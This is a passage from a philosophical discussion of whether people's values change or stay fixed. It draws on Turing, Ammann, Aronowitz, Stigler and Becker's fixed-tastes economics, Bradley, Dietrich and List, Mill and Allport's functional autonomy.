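An agent's values can change under a revision rule that never does, though this may sound like a contradiction. Turing raised the same puzzle about machines that learn. He asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes. He answered that those rules don't change, and that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and are valid only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States but didn't explain it. Presumably he meant that Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws while the Constitution stays the same. In the notation used here, R corresponds to the Constitution and V(t) to the ordinary laws in force at time t.

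But the Constitution can also change, through a procedure it sets out. A revision rule might likewise change with age. Perhaps each poem moves a girl a quarter of the way towards the felt reward when she is fifteen, but only a tenth of the way when she is fifty. We could describe this as a change in her revision rule or as a single fixed rule that takes her age into account, and both descriptions would predict the same behaviour. So whether R is fixed depends partly on how we choose to write it down.

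Turing thought that to imitate an adult mind, one should build a machine like a child's mind and then educate it. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He gave an example of how such a machine could acquire an aim that its designer never wrote into it. Suppose the designer builds it to carry out any instruction that it classes as well established. The teacher says "Do your homework now." The machine already holds that everything the teacher says is true, so it classes the instruction as well established and starts the homework. This is a new aim but probably not a new final value, because the machine would presumably drop it if it stopped accepting what the teacher says as true.

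He also thought it wise to give a learning machine a random element, because trying things at random is sometimes a better way to find a solution than trying them in order. If people have a similar random element, R determines only how likely each change is. Twins could then read the same four poems in the same week, and only one might come to love poetry.

Step 2 resembles a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that machines could learn, but that this didn't show they couldn't. He answered the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new by asking how anyone could be certain that his own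 original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He answered the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines surprised him frequently, and that people who find this hard to believe assume that a mind that knows a fact also sees all its consequences at once. Similarly, someone could write down V(0) and R without knowing which values would result.

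The remark about the seed puts people and machines on the same level by casting doubt on whether people originate anything. If we take it seriously, we may conclude that Mill's love of Wordsworth was in the seed too. Whether it was depends on how much the seed determines, just as an acorn can only grow into an oak but the wind determines which way it leans.

### Ammann's case for malleable values

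Ammann argues that human values are malleable, by which she means that they can change and typically do over a lifetime. She distinguishes three kinds of change:

- In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same matter. Anna used to eat meat and becomes a vegetarian after changing her values about animals.
- In value development, someone gains a value without losing one. Bob has always valued courage and comes to value compassion as well.
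- In value refinement, someone comes to hold a more detailed version of a value she already has. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things and now thinks that it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

Bob's case is the closest to step 1, provided that he was indifferent to compassion before. Clara's is further from it, because she never thought honesty was worthless. Anna, like other vegetarians, may have changed only her beliefs.

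Ammann proposes that someone's values have really changed only if the change could, in the relevant sense, have taken a different path. Clara might instead have come to care about whether people are honest willingly or only out of duty, or have decided that white lies are acceptable. If her development could have gone only one way, Ammann would allow that a fixed value had been latent in her from the start and merely unfolded.

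She admits that "in the relevant sense" hides some difficulties. If R has no random element, Clara could not have turned out differently given the same starting values and experiences. The test makes more sense if we hold V(0) and R fixed and vary only the experiences. Poetry then passes in the case of the twins, because the same girl with a different teacher would not have come to value it. But penicillin also passes in the case of the sister with pneumonia, because the agent would have had a different attitude to the drug if someone had told it something else about it. The test therefore can't distinguish a change in final values from a change in derived ones, though it does distinguish change from unfolding.

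It also excludes some changes that step 1 would include. Most children think romance is silly, and most of them later care about it a good deal. If they would have done so whatever their experiences, this is the unfolding of a latent value by Ammann's test. But a seven-year-old who sees nothing in romance doesn't treat it as a source of reasons, so she doesn't value it by the definition used here. When she comes to value it, V(t) has changed.

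Ammann uses the example of a child who finds any violence atrocious to answer a possible defense of fixed values, that all values are latent in this way. The child might become a pacifist, or she might decide that the best way to reduce violence is for the state to have a monopoly on force. We don't know which. If the answer is already in the child but we can't see it, Ammann says, then accepting the theory of latent values means believing in something unobservable that doesn't improve our predictions. The answer might instead be unsettled and depend on what she lives through. Her values would then be malleable, although her early horror of violence makes some outcomes more likely than others.

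The example supports Ammann less than it seems to, because the pacifist and the supporter of a strong state may share the final value of minimizing violence and disagree about how to achieve it. A defender of fixed values would welcome a child who grew into either. In a better example, the child could come to care about quite different things for their own sake. She might grow up to love either mountains or machines, depending on whether she spends her summers with an aunt who climbs or an uncle who repairs tractors. It is harder to find a shared final value behind both of those outcomes.

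Ammann relies most on the argument from open-endedness. People have limited minds and don't start life with a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. A person could have held all her later values latently only if her picture of the world had already included everything she would ever come to care about. Ammann finds that very unlikely, and concludes that people can come to value genuinely new things only by changing their values. She mentions reliable contraception, which changed attitudes to sex and marriage, and artificial wombs, which may change attitudes to parenthood in ways nobody can predict now.

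A person's values can apply to things she has never thought of, as a liking for sweet things applies to a first mango. Similarly, someone who wants women to be free to run their own lives may form an opinion on artificial wombs within a minute of hearing about them, without gaining a new final value. The argument from open-endedness therefore refutes the idea that V(0) is a finished list of everything a person will ever value, but not the idea that V(0) consists of a few general values that she applies to new cases. To refute the second idea, Ammann would need cases in which what a person comes to value about the new thing is also new to her.

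### Whether values form a single list

So far, V(t) has been a list of things with a number beside each. Aronowitz argues that not all human values fit this form. She imagines a woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law. Masha is now an atheist and explicitly rejects rules such as the separation of meat and dairy, and her feelings match her opinions. But when she plans her time, she still treats Shabbat, the day of rest, as separate from the rest of the week and counts days from sunset. When she thinks about lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy.

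Aronowitz uses the term "state space" for how an agent divides up its options and the possible states of the world. Two people who like the same things to the same degree can act differently because their state spaces differ. Suppose Masha rates a spicy lamb dish at 9, roast chicken at 3, a spicy cheese curry at 7 and macaroni cheese at 7, and judges each kind of food by the average of its dishes. If she first decides between meat and dairy, she chooses dairy, which averages 7 against 6 for meat, and eats a dish she rates at 7. If she first decides between spicy and mild, with the same ratings, she chooses spicy, which averages 8 against 5 for mild, and then picks the lamb, which she rates at 9.

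An ideal reasoner would compare all four dishes and choose the lamb whichever question she started with. Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. It applies to people because they can't consider every possibility, and because updating their state space each time their values changed would take too much effort.

Aronowitz's evidence that state spaces have sources other than current values comes mostly from studies of how people divide a stream of events into parts. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use a single verb. Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim showed videos to speakers of both languages and asked them to press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it at a change of direction, though nobody supposes that they care more about such changes.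 Aronowitz says she knows of no attempt to test whether people's past values survive in their state spaces, as Masha's do. She infers that they could, since people store such divisions in memory, which is often slow to update.

Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. She has given up her old values in one sense but still holds them in another, because the way she divides up her options is part of what she values. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Masha feels nothing when she eats a cheeseburger, doesn't count its ingredients as a reason against it, and would see nothing wrong in serving one to a friend. By the definition of valuing used here, she has lost the value and kept only a habit of thought. Aronowitz's description would be right if the cheeseburger made her uneasy and the unease seemed fitting to her.

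State spaces can help produce values even if they are not values themselves. Aronowitz describes Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with a brother who does. Zaid picks up his brother's way of dividing up the world and starts to make distinctions that matter to birds. On her view, this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, since it's better for one's values to fit together. Even if he has no such reason, he may be more likely to come to care. Someone who has never noticed whether windows have a visible coating, for example, is unlikely to mind that birds fly into uncoated ones.

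Changes like Zaid's make the starting-values reading harder to state, because two people could start with the same list of values but divide up their options differently. The formulas can allow for this if V(t) and the agent's state space together determine what the agent does and what it comes to value. That makes the revision rule more complicated, and therefore easier to fit to any life.

### Why some revision rule fits any life

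Once a life is over, we can always find a revision rule that fits it. We write down the person's values on each date and what happened to her in between, then define the rule as whatever turns each set of values into the next. If the same values and the same kind of experience led to one result in March and another in June, we add the month to the rule. So on the whole-system reading, the claim that people act only on their programming fits any life anyone could live, and it has no counterexamples because it predicts nothing.

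The twin who read four poems valued poetry at 0 before she started, and at 2.5, 4.4, 5.8 and 6.8 after each poem in turn. These numbers fit the rule that she moves a quarter of the way towards 10 with each poem. They also fit the rule that she does this for the first four poems and then loses all interest in poetry. After a fifth poem, she would value poetry at 7.6 by the first rule and at 0 by the second, and we can't tell from her past values which rule is right. Aronowitz notes a similar problem with state spaces. The same state space may suit many combinations of rewards and expectations, so we can't infer exactly what an agent finds rewarding from how it divides up its options.

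The current-values reading can become empty in a similar way. Critics of the Humean theory say that it is true only if "desire" means any mental state that can cause an action when combined with a belief about means. Whatever moved someone to act would then be a desire by definition. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, tries to avoid this problem by giving desires effects besides action. For example, someone who wants a thing is pleased when it becomes more likely and tends to notice whatever she associates with it. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen looks at the pie, not the grain of the wooden table. If people regularly acted to get things that they hardly noticed and whose prospect didn't please them, that would count against the theory.

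A revision rule may govern how each person's values change, even though nobody has found it and even if nobody ever does. Turing argued that no amount of searching could entitle us to say that there are no complete laws of human behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. The program followed a definite rule, but people couldn't have worked out the rule from its replies. Because a rule for changing values could stay hidden in the same way, believing that it exists doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect one change of values over another.

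The whole-system reading has content when its defender writes down a rule before seeing the changes it is meant to explain. In the twins' case, this would be easy if we could measure how much they value poetry. Suppose we know only that each poem moves the reader's value a constant fraction of the way towards a constant reward. If her value starts at 0, then reaches 2.5 after the first poem and 4.375 after the second, we can work out the fraction and the reward. The second rise is three-quarters of the first, so each poem closes a quarter of the gap. A quarter of the initial gap was 2.5, so the reward must be 10. The rule now predicts 5.8 after the third poem and 6.8 after the fourth, so it is wrong if she is at 3 after the fourth.

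The rule would be even more informative if it applied to more than one person. If her sister later reads the same poems and ends up at 1, a defender who says the sister has a different rule gives up most of the original rule's predictions. A useful rule must also exclude some possible lives. The twins' rule excludes a girl who comes to love poetry without reading or hearing any, and a girl whose interest in poetry falls while every poem feels as good as the one before.

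Real people are harder to measure than the twins, but the same method would work in principle. Researchers could record what several hundred people value and what happens to them over some years, fit a revision rule to half of them, and use it to predict how the other half's values changed. They would have to measure each experience without knowing how the person's values changed afterward. If they decided that a poem had been a "powerful experience" only after learning that its reader had come to love poetry, the rule would fit everyone again.

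## Explaining changed preferences by fixed basic tastes

Some preferences change only because a person learns something new. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who may take one of two lottery tickets and doesn't mind which. She then learns that the ticket on the left has won this week's draw, and she now strongly prefers it, though her desire for a winning ticket hasn't changed.

Decision theorists describe this sort of learning with a rule known as Bayesian conditioning. Let P stand for a person's degrees of belief before she learns that A is true, and Q for her degrees of belief afterwards. Then for any claim B,

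Q(B) = P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability she gave to B supposing A was true. Suppose the tickets carry five-digit numbers, so that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning. She has seen the number 12345 on the left ticket, though there is a small chance she misread it. So before the draw, she thinks it 99.999 percent likely that the left ticket wins if the winning number is 12345. When she hears that 12345 has won, her probability that the left ticket wins rises to 99.999 percent. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the expected utility of the left ticket has risen from 0.00001 to 0.99999. The utilities of winning and losing haven't changed, as in the penicillin case.

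The lottery ticket is clearly not a counterexample to fixed values. It is harder to explain with fixed values why someone comes to love an opera she used to find tedious, because no fact she has learned seems to account for the change.

### Music as a skill

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) claimed that they could explain such cases without any change in basic tastes. They took the proverb to mean that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, whereas people usually take it to mean that an argument has to stop when it comes down to a difference of taste. On their reading, we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When people's behaviour changes, an economist who holds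 this fixed-tastes thesis looks for a change in incomes or prices, including prices that nobody pays in money.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This looks like an exception to the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that each additional unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the last. Marshall answered that the law assumes constant tastes, and that here the man's tastes change. Stigler and Becker thought this explained very little.

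In their account, people don't basically want concert tickets or recordings. They want music appreciation, which they have to produce for themselves out of time and skill. Three equations describe how they do it:

U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

S at time j = h(M at j − 1, M at j − 2, …, E at j)

U is the person's utility, M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and enjoys, and Z is everything else she enjoys. Appreciation depends on t, the time she spends on music, and S, her skill as a listener, which Stigler and Becker call music capital. Her skill depends on all her past appreciation and on E, her education and other training. Stigler and Becker assume that more time and more skill increase appreciation, and that an extra hour produces more of it for a more skilled listener.

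The function U stays the same throughout her life. What changes is the cost to her of a unit of appreciation, which economists call its shadow price because no shop charges it:

shadow price = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time (her wage), MP is the appreciation that one more hour would produce, and A is the value of the future time she saves by becoming a better listener now. As her skill grows, MP rises and w/MP falls. She then consumes more music appreciation because its price has fallen, just as people eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. A shrinks with age because an old listener has fewer years left to use new skill, so the price may rise again late in life.

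Suppose an hour of music gives a woman 1 unit of satisfaction plus 0.1 for each hour she has already heard, while an hour of cards always gives her 3. Her first hour of music yields 1 unit, her eleventh yields 2, and her twenty-first yields 3, the same as cards. Every later hour yields more than cards. A unit of satisfaction from music takes her an hour at the start, but only twenty minutes by the twenty-first hour. Offered an evening of either, she would probably choose cards after five hours of music and music after fifty. The rule that gives her satisfaction from hours and skill is the same both times, though her friends would say that her tastes had changed.

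Someone who always chose the more satisfying activity for the next hour would play cards forever and never find this out. Stigler and Becker explain the early hours of music as an investment. Each hour of music adds 0.1 to every later hour of music. If she has 41 free hours and will spend them all on music, the first hour is worth 1 immediately and 0.1 × 40 = 4 later, for a total of 5, more than the 3 she would get from an hour of cards. Her first 20 hours of music yield 39 units, against 60 from cards, but she makes up the loss by the end of the forty-first hour, when either activity would have yielded 123. Over 100 hours, music would yield 595 and cards 300, but if she had only 30 hours, she would get more from cards.

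An impatient person would give less weight to the later hours and might not begin at all. But Stigler and Becker hold that fixed tastes, applied consistently, rule out impatience, because a desire for next year's pleasures that grew as the year approached would be a changing taste. They predict that time spent on music is more of an investment for the young, and that young people also adapt faster to a lasting change in their surroundings. Older people have skills that suit the old conditions and less time to benefit from new skills, even if they want exactly what the young want.

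The investment explanation assumes that people foresee what they will get. Mill expected no relief from Wordsworth's shorter poems, so he can't have been reading them as an investment. A defender of fixed tastes can accept that something else, such as curiosity, a teacher or a friend, often gets people through the first hours. Or people may have stable tastes and not know what they are. *Preference Discovery*, a paper about the idea that we learn our own tastes through consumption, takes its epigraph from *Green Eggs and Ham*, the children's book in which a character refuses a dish until he tries it and finds that he likes it. On this view, the first hour of music may be as good as the fortieth, and the listener had guessed wrong about it. On Stigler and Becker's view, the first hour is worse. So liking something at the first try suggests discovery, while coming to like it only after months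 of boredom looks more like skill.

### Heroin and fashion

Stigler and Becker call music a "beneficial" addiction because past listening adds to the listener's skill. Heroin, they suggest, works the other way round. The user takes heroin to produce euphoria, but each bout of euphoria reduces his stock of "euphoric capital", so he later needs more heroin to produce the same euphoria. Whether he gives up heroin depends on how far he cuts back on euphoria as it becomes harder to produce.

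Suppose, for example, that a dose at first gives him 10 units of euphoria and he takes two doses a day, for a total of 20 units. After a year, a dose gives him only 5. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria and settles for 16 units, he now needs 3.2 doses a day, so he uses 60 percent more heroin but enjoys less euphoria. If he were willing to settle for 8 units, he would cut down to 1.6 doses. Stigler and Becker argue that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds so little to the price of euphoria, whereas the usual explanation is that addicts ignore the price of heroin because they are addicted. On this account, taxing a harmfully addictive drug or jailing its dealers will mostly make addicts poorer, without reducing their use by much.

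Fashion seems an even clearer case of changing taste, since a jacket with shoulder pads looks the same now as it did in the 1980s. Stigler and Becker reply that people who follow fashion want social distinction, and that the jacket used to supply it. They write a person's distinction as

R = D + h

where D is what her social surroundings contribute and h is what she contributes herself, by dressing well, giving to the right charities or working in a prestigious occupation. When other people spend more on their own distinction, her D falls, because distinction is scarce and one person's gain is generally another's loss. She then has a reason to raise h, and so people often feel forced into a new fashion that they didn't ask for.

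Stigler and Becker treat advertising in a similar way. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had written that its main purpose is to create new desires. Stigler and Becker answer that an advertisement for jewellery makes people believe, correctly or not, that a given piece will bring them more prestige, while their desire for prestige stays the same. This resembles the case of the lottery ticket, except that the news may be false.

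### Three ways to model a change of mind

Music appreciation and distinction have to be in the utility function from the start, but a theorist who wants to keep some things fixed need not keep everything fixed. Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models that allow progressively more to change:

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
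| Classical conditioning | The person's information | Her basic beliefs and desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Her information and her prior beliefs | Her basic desires |
| Generalized conditioning | Her information, prior beliefs and basic desires | None of these |

Classical conditioning is the rule that we applied to the lottery ticket. It assumes that she becomes certain of something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with cases in which she doesn't. Suppose that she hears the winning number on a crackling radio and is 80 percent sure that it was 12345 and 20 percent sure that it was 12845. Her new probability that the left ticket wins is the average of what she would believe in each case, weighted by how likely she now thinks the case is:

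Q(B) = P(B | A₁) × Q(A₁) + P(B | A₂) × Q(A₂)

That comes to 0.8 × 0.99999 plus 0.2 × roughly 0, or about 0.8. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* also covers people who change how strongly they think one thing supports another, and argues that they can do so without learning any new fact. The ticket holder might think it over and decide that a street seller's tickets are as likely to be forged as genuine. She would then want the ticket less, though she cares about money as much as ever.

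Generalized conditioning abandons the fixed-tastes thesis. It allows a basic desire to change and specifies what else must change with it. Suppose a woman comes to value an evening of music by 4 units more, compared with an evening without it. If she thinks a weekend in Vienna has an 80 percent chance of including such an evening, the weekend becomes more desirable to her by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units, compared with a weekend that has no chance of music. This assumes that she values Vienna's other attractions as much as before. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley describes such changes as people making up their minds, rather than as mechanical results of fixed desires and new information.

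His model takes it as given that the woman came to care more about music, without explaining why, and keeps her other preferences consistent with that change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, also complains that the model is unrealistic and leaves out an important way preferences change. Still, the model removes one advantage Stigler and Becker had. Strohmaier and Messerli think that in 1977 the two economists could fairly have said that nobody had a theory of changing tastes as rigorous as the theory of stable ones. That is less true now, although theories of changing tastes remain underdeveloped.

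### Properties that come to matter

Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009) that the standard theory can't account for preferences that change through experience without new information. In the model they offer in *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), a person responds to some properties of a thing but not necessarily to all. A man who has had gallstones may start choosing food for its healthiness and stop caring how rich it tastes. He already knew that cream was unhealthy, but this hadn't affected his choices.

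Dietrich and List call the set of properties that move a person at a given time her motivational state, M. Behind her preferences lies a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers option x to option y in state M if the properties in M that x has rank above the properties in M that y has. Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation is

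sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither

If both properties matter to her, she prefers a healthy cake with no sugar to an unhealthy sweet one. If only sweetness matters, she prefers the sweet one. If neither matters, she is indifferent among all the cakes. Her preferences can go back and forth while the ranking of the four combinations stays the same.

The model leaves us free to say which properties matter, but Dietrich and List show that adding even one definite assumption stops it from fitting every possible behaviour. Suppose no more than three properties ever matter to a person at once. Three properties make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so she can have at most eight levels of preference. If she ranked nine cakes from best to worst without a tie, the assumption would be wrong. A better test would link each motivational state to a situation we can observe, such as having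 had gallstones, and state the weighing relation in advance.

This model suits a person who starts out indifferent. Someone who has never responded to the sound of verse is indifferent between a poem and a prose summary of it. After a good teacher reads the poem aloud, she prefers the poem, and we needn't suppose that she has learned any facts or that the weighing relation has changed. A defender of fixed values can therefore say that the weighing relation is what stays fixed. Dietrich and List offer a way to describe this relation as a stable preference over options as the person perceives them. Someone who thinks a caffè latte and an Australian flat white are the same drink will be indifferent between them. If she learns to tell them apart, she may prefer one because of a preference between the two perceived drinks that the theorist says she had all along.

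The model is less helpful with people who dislike something for what it is. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student, Paris, choosing between courses. Her weighing relation ranks every combination of properties that includes a lot of mathematics below having no relevant properties at all. No matter how her attention shifts, she will never prefer physics to medicine with a great professor. For her to become an ardent mathematician, her weighing relation would have to change, and Dietrich and List don't describe how it could. The claim that it never changes would be a bold psychological law, and Strohmaier and Messerli see nothing irrational in a student who comes to weigh mathematics differently.

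### Whether the hidden goods are real

Stigler and Becker's equations fit the behaviour of the woman who moved from cards to music, but so would a theory in which her taste for music grows by 0.1 with every hour of music she hears. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that finding a model with stable preferences that fits some behaviour does not show that those preferences exist.

The two theories could predict different behaviour in this case. If her tastes simply grow with exposure and she judges by the tastes she has now, she has no reason to begin, however much free time she has ahead. If she is investing in a skill, she should be more likely to begin the more time she has left to use it. So evidence that people take up difficult pleasures when they have long futures ahead of them, and avoid them otherwise, would favour Stigler and Becker. The fact that people who hear a lot of music come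 to like it doesn't favour either theory.

Stigler and Becker dismiss changed tastes as "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures". Bradley, quoted by Strohmaier and Messerli, replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc and no better supported by evidence. To explain heroin use, Stigler and Becker have to assume euphoria, a stock of euphoric capital and a demand for euphoria that barely responds to price. The child who finds romance silly at seven but cares about it at seventeen is harder for them to explain, because she has had no past romances from which to build up skill. If they said that puberty raised her romantic capital, "capital" would just mean whatever made her change.

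The charge is weaker against Stigler and Becker's account of fashion. If people want distinction, they should follow fashion in things that others can see and that soon wear out. Stigler and Becker note that nobody cares whether a car's pistons are fashionable, and that there is more fashion in furniture than in houses. A theorist who said only that tastes in clothes are fickle would have had no reason to expect either pattern. The hidden good, distinction, helps explain both, and Strohmaier and Messerli agree that someone who saw changed tastes everywhere might never have thought of it.

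Dietrich and List also object that treating every change of preference as a response to information keeps preferences simple by making the person's mind implausibly complicated. The theorist has to describe the options in such fine detail that the person's preferences over them never change, and then say that she has only learned which of them she is likely to get. With 20 properties that an option might have or lack, she has more than a million combinations to rank. She could perhaps do that by a simple rule, such as adding up points. But if she learns by conditioning, she must also have given some probability beforehand to every outcome that would later matter to her, including those she had never thought of. And because conditioning only rules possibilities out, it cannot easily explain a preference that switches back and forth, like that of the drinker who stays out of a bar because he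 knows what he will want once he is inside.

This objection is stronger against explanations from information than against the account of music. Stigler and Becker's listener doesn't need a list of outcomes with a probability for each, because her skill is what changes. She can also lose that skill, so she could return to cards after some years without a concert. Strohmaier and Messerli nevertheless see a similar strategy in the account of fashion, which replaces a choice between two jackets with one between two jackets that bring different amounts of distinction.

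Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that if preferences are states of a person's brain, something that alters the brain can alter them directly. Heroin can disrupt the brain so severely that it would be surprising if every basic preference stayed the same. Sleep deprivation, brain damage, and ordinary events such as pregnancy and growing up may have similar effects. Stigler and Becker give no reason to think that all these causes leave basic preferences unchanged.

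Defenders of fixed basic tastes could answer that the same changes in the brain might affect a person's capacity to get euphoria from heroin but not her desire for euphoria. We can't tell which of the two a drug has changed just from knowing that it acts on the brain. But if basic tastes never change, then every case of injury, puberty and addiction must change only people's capacities. That seems very unlikely, and a single exception would refute the thesis.

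### What the fixed-tastes side can still say

The best defense of Stigler and Becker is that a change in taste is too easy an explanation. If opera ticket sales rise, we can always say that people have come to like opera more, and we would have said the opposite if sales had fallen. Changes in prices and incomes are harder to invent, and their effects follow known laws, such as that people generally buy less of a thing when its price goes up. An economist who won't appeal to tastes has to keep looking for a cause, and may find, for example, that the opera house has started printing the words in English.

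They also claimed that no other approach had "remotely comparable generality and power". Strohmaier and Messerli reply that this can't be right as it stands, since a theory that allows preferences to change includes stable preferences as a special case. A more charitable reading is that stable preferences are enough to explain everything and make for a simpler theory. But when a theorist has to add euphoric capital and a special demand curve to avoid saying that a drug changed what someone wants, a theory with changing preferences may be simpler.

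Economists have another motive for assuming that tastes are fixed. They often judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) says that if the economy shapes those preferences, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held on to fixed preferences so stubbornly. It gives them a reason to wish that tastes were fixed, but it isn't evidence that they are. He proposes studying how preferences change. He suggests that people tend to resist a change in what they consume, adapt to it once it has happened, and then resist moving away from their new consumption pattern.

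Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis couldn't be proved directly. They even called it trivial, in that it only amounts to advice that economists apply their usual methods as widely as possible. That may be very good advice for research even if some basic tastes do change. A doctor who always looks for an infection before blaming the patient's nerves will make some useful discoveries, even though some patients' symptoms do come from their nerves.

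Even if the thesis were true, it would not show that people's values stay the same in the sense of "valuing" used so far. Before the card player had heard any music, music appreciation already had weight in U, but she didn't look forward to concerts, feel sorry to miss one or see any reason to keep an evening free for one. After a hundred hours of listening, she does all three. She has come to value music though U has not changed. Like the twins' fixed reward function, U is part of her revision rule rather than a list of what she values.

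### Whether any preference is fundamental

Stigler and Becker and most of their critics assume that some preferences are basic and argue about whether these ever change. Bradley doubts that any preferences are basic. He raised this doubt against the economist Ken Binmore, who wanted preferences, beliefs and judgments about what is feasible to be independent of one another. As Bradley reads Binmore, a preference is intrinsic only if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley thinks we have no such preferences. For example, most people would like to be rich, but not if they learned that their neighbours' envy would get them killed.

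Strohmaier and Messerli accept that preferences of Binmore's kind may not exist. Their own definition is weaker, since it allows new information to destroy a fundamental preference. They also point out that people can differ in which of their preferences is fundamental. One believer wants to do good and obeys God because she thinks God commands what is good. Another wants to obey God and does good because God commands it. The two may behave identically for decades, but if both lost their faith, only the first would keep her reason to do good.

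The idea of a basic preference seems more natural in some versions of decision theory than in others. In Leonard Savage's version, utilities belong to final consequences, and a person's preferences between acts follow from these utilities together with her beliefs, so the theory treats preferences between consequences as basic from the outset. Jeffrey's version, which Bradley builds on, gives a degree of desirability to every proposition, from "I am rich" to "it rains on Sunday", and doesn't mark any of them as basic. One can add a distinction between basic and derived preferences to Jeffrey's theory, but the theory doesn't require it.

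If Bradley is right that each of our preferences depends on others and on our beliefs, then no preference is basic. We could still tell changes that start from a desire from changes that start from a belief, but Stigler and Becker's fixed-tastes thesis would be hard to defend, because it requires a set of basic tastes that stay the same whatever a person learns and lives through. Such tastes are close to what Binmore meant by intrinsic preferences.

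## Values changed by habit, exposure, bodily need and circumstance

On Stigler and Becker's account, a listener could deliberately develop a love of music by treating the dull early hours as an investment. Most people who come to care about something do so without planning to, through repeated practice or exposure, a bodily need, or a lack of alternatives, and notice the change later.

### Means that become ends

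People who want a thing only for what it brings sometimes come to want it for itself. Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money. Coins are no more desirable in themselves than shiny pebbles, and people first want them for what they buy. But people so regularly associate money with getting what they want that many come to desire it for itself. Mill noticed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desire for the things it buys fades. Someone who valued money only as a means would want less of it as he wanted fewer things, so for a miser money looks like a final value.

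Mill thought that people come to love power, fame and virtue in much the same way, though power and fame seem to give a little pleasure of their own from the start. He was glad of this, writing that life would have few sources of happiness if things people were at first indifferent to could not come to give more lasting pleasure than the primitive pleasures do.

Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness. He reconciled this with the love of money by saying that money can become part of a person's happiness, so that having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" between admitting that people desire money for itself and arguing that they desire only pleasure. But even if Mill can answer Moore, he can't use happiness to show that a miser's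 values have stayed the same. The miser may desire only happiness at both six and sixty, but by sixty his happiness has come to include money, so what he would grieve to lose has changed.

Mill's claim can be checked to some extent, because he says that someone who took no pleasure in being virtuous, and felt no pain at falling short, would not love virtue or would want it only for its benefits. Yet he admits that a person of settled virtue goes on acting well even when the pleasure has shrunk or pain outweighs it. He explains that the will begins as "the child of desire", but people can later will from habit what they no longer desire. A man may, for example, go on checking share prices at breakfast for years after he has stopped caring about them. So conduct that outlasts its original reward doesn't by itself show that someone has a new final value.

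### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned the idea into a general theory of adult motives. He argued against Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced such motives to a few instincts. McDougall thought, for instance, that a collector of bric-a-brac draws his enthusiasm from the parental instinct. Allport accepted that every adult motive has a history reaching back to infancy. But he held that a mature motive has functional autonomy, meaning that it no longer depends on the motive it grew out of, just as a tree no longer feeds on its seed.

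In one of his examples, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, and his longing for the sea is as strong as ever. In another, a young mother who is indifferent to her baby, or even hates it, looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in her old age. By caring for the child, she comes to love it. The child grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticize her for indulging him, but she sticks by him. None of her original motives can explain this, because each has either lapsed or become a reason to let him go.

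If there are such mothers, they seem to be instances of step 1 of the argument from changed values. A defender of fixed values could say that looking after the baby only triggered a maternal instinct they already had. The sailor's love of ships is harder to explain this way, since people have no inborn love of ships.

Allport also cited experiments, several of them on rats. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when they were full. The psychologist W. C. Olson made rats scratch and clean their ears by irritating them with collodion, a solution that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching a great deal. Factory workers who had speeded up for special incentives also kept up the pace after the incentives ended. These experiments are good evidence that behaviour can outlast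 its cause, but weak evidence about values. The rats had probably not come to care about scratching, and the workers may simply have got used to the pace. A better case is the student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and is then absorbed in the subject for life. Allport says such students aren't happy without their subject, so they have feelings about it as well as a habit.

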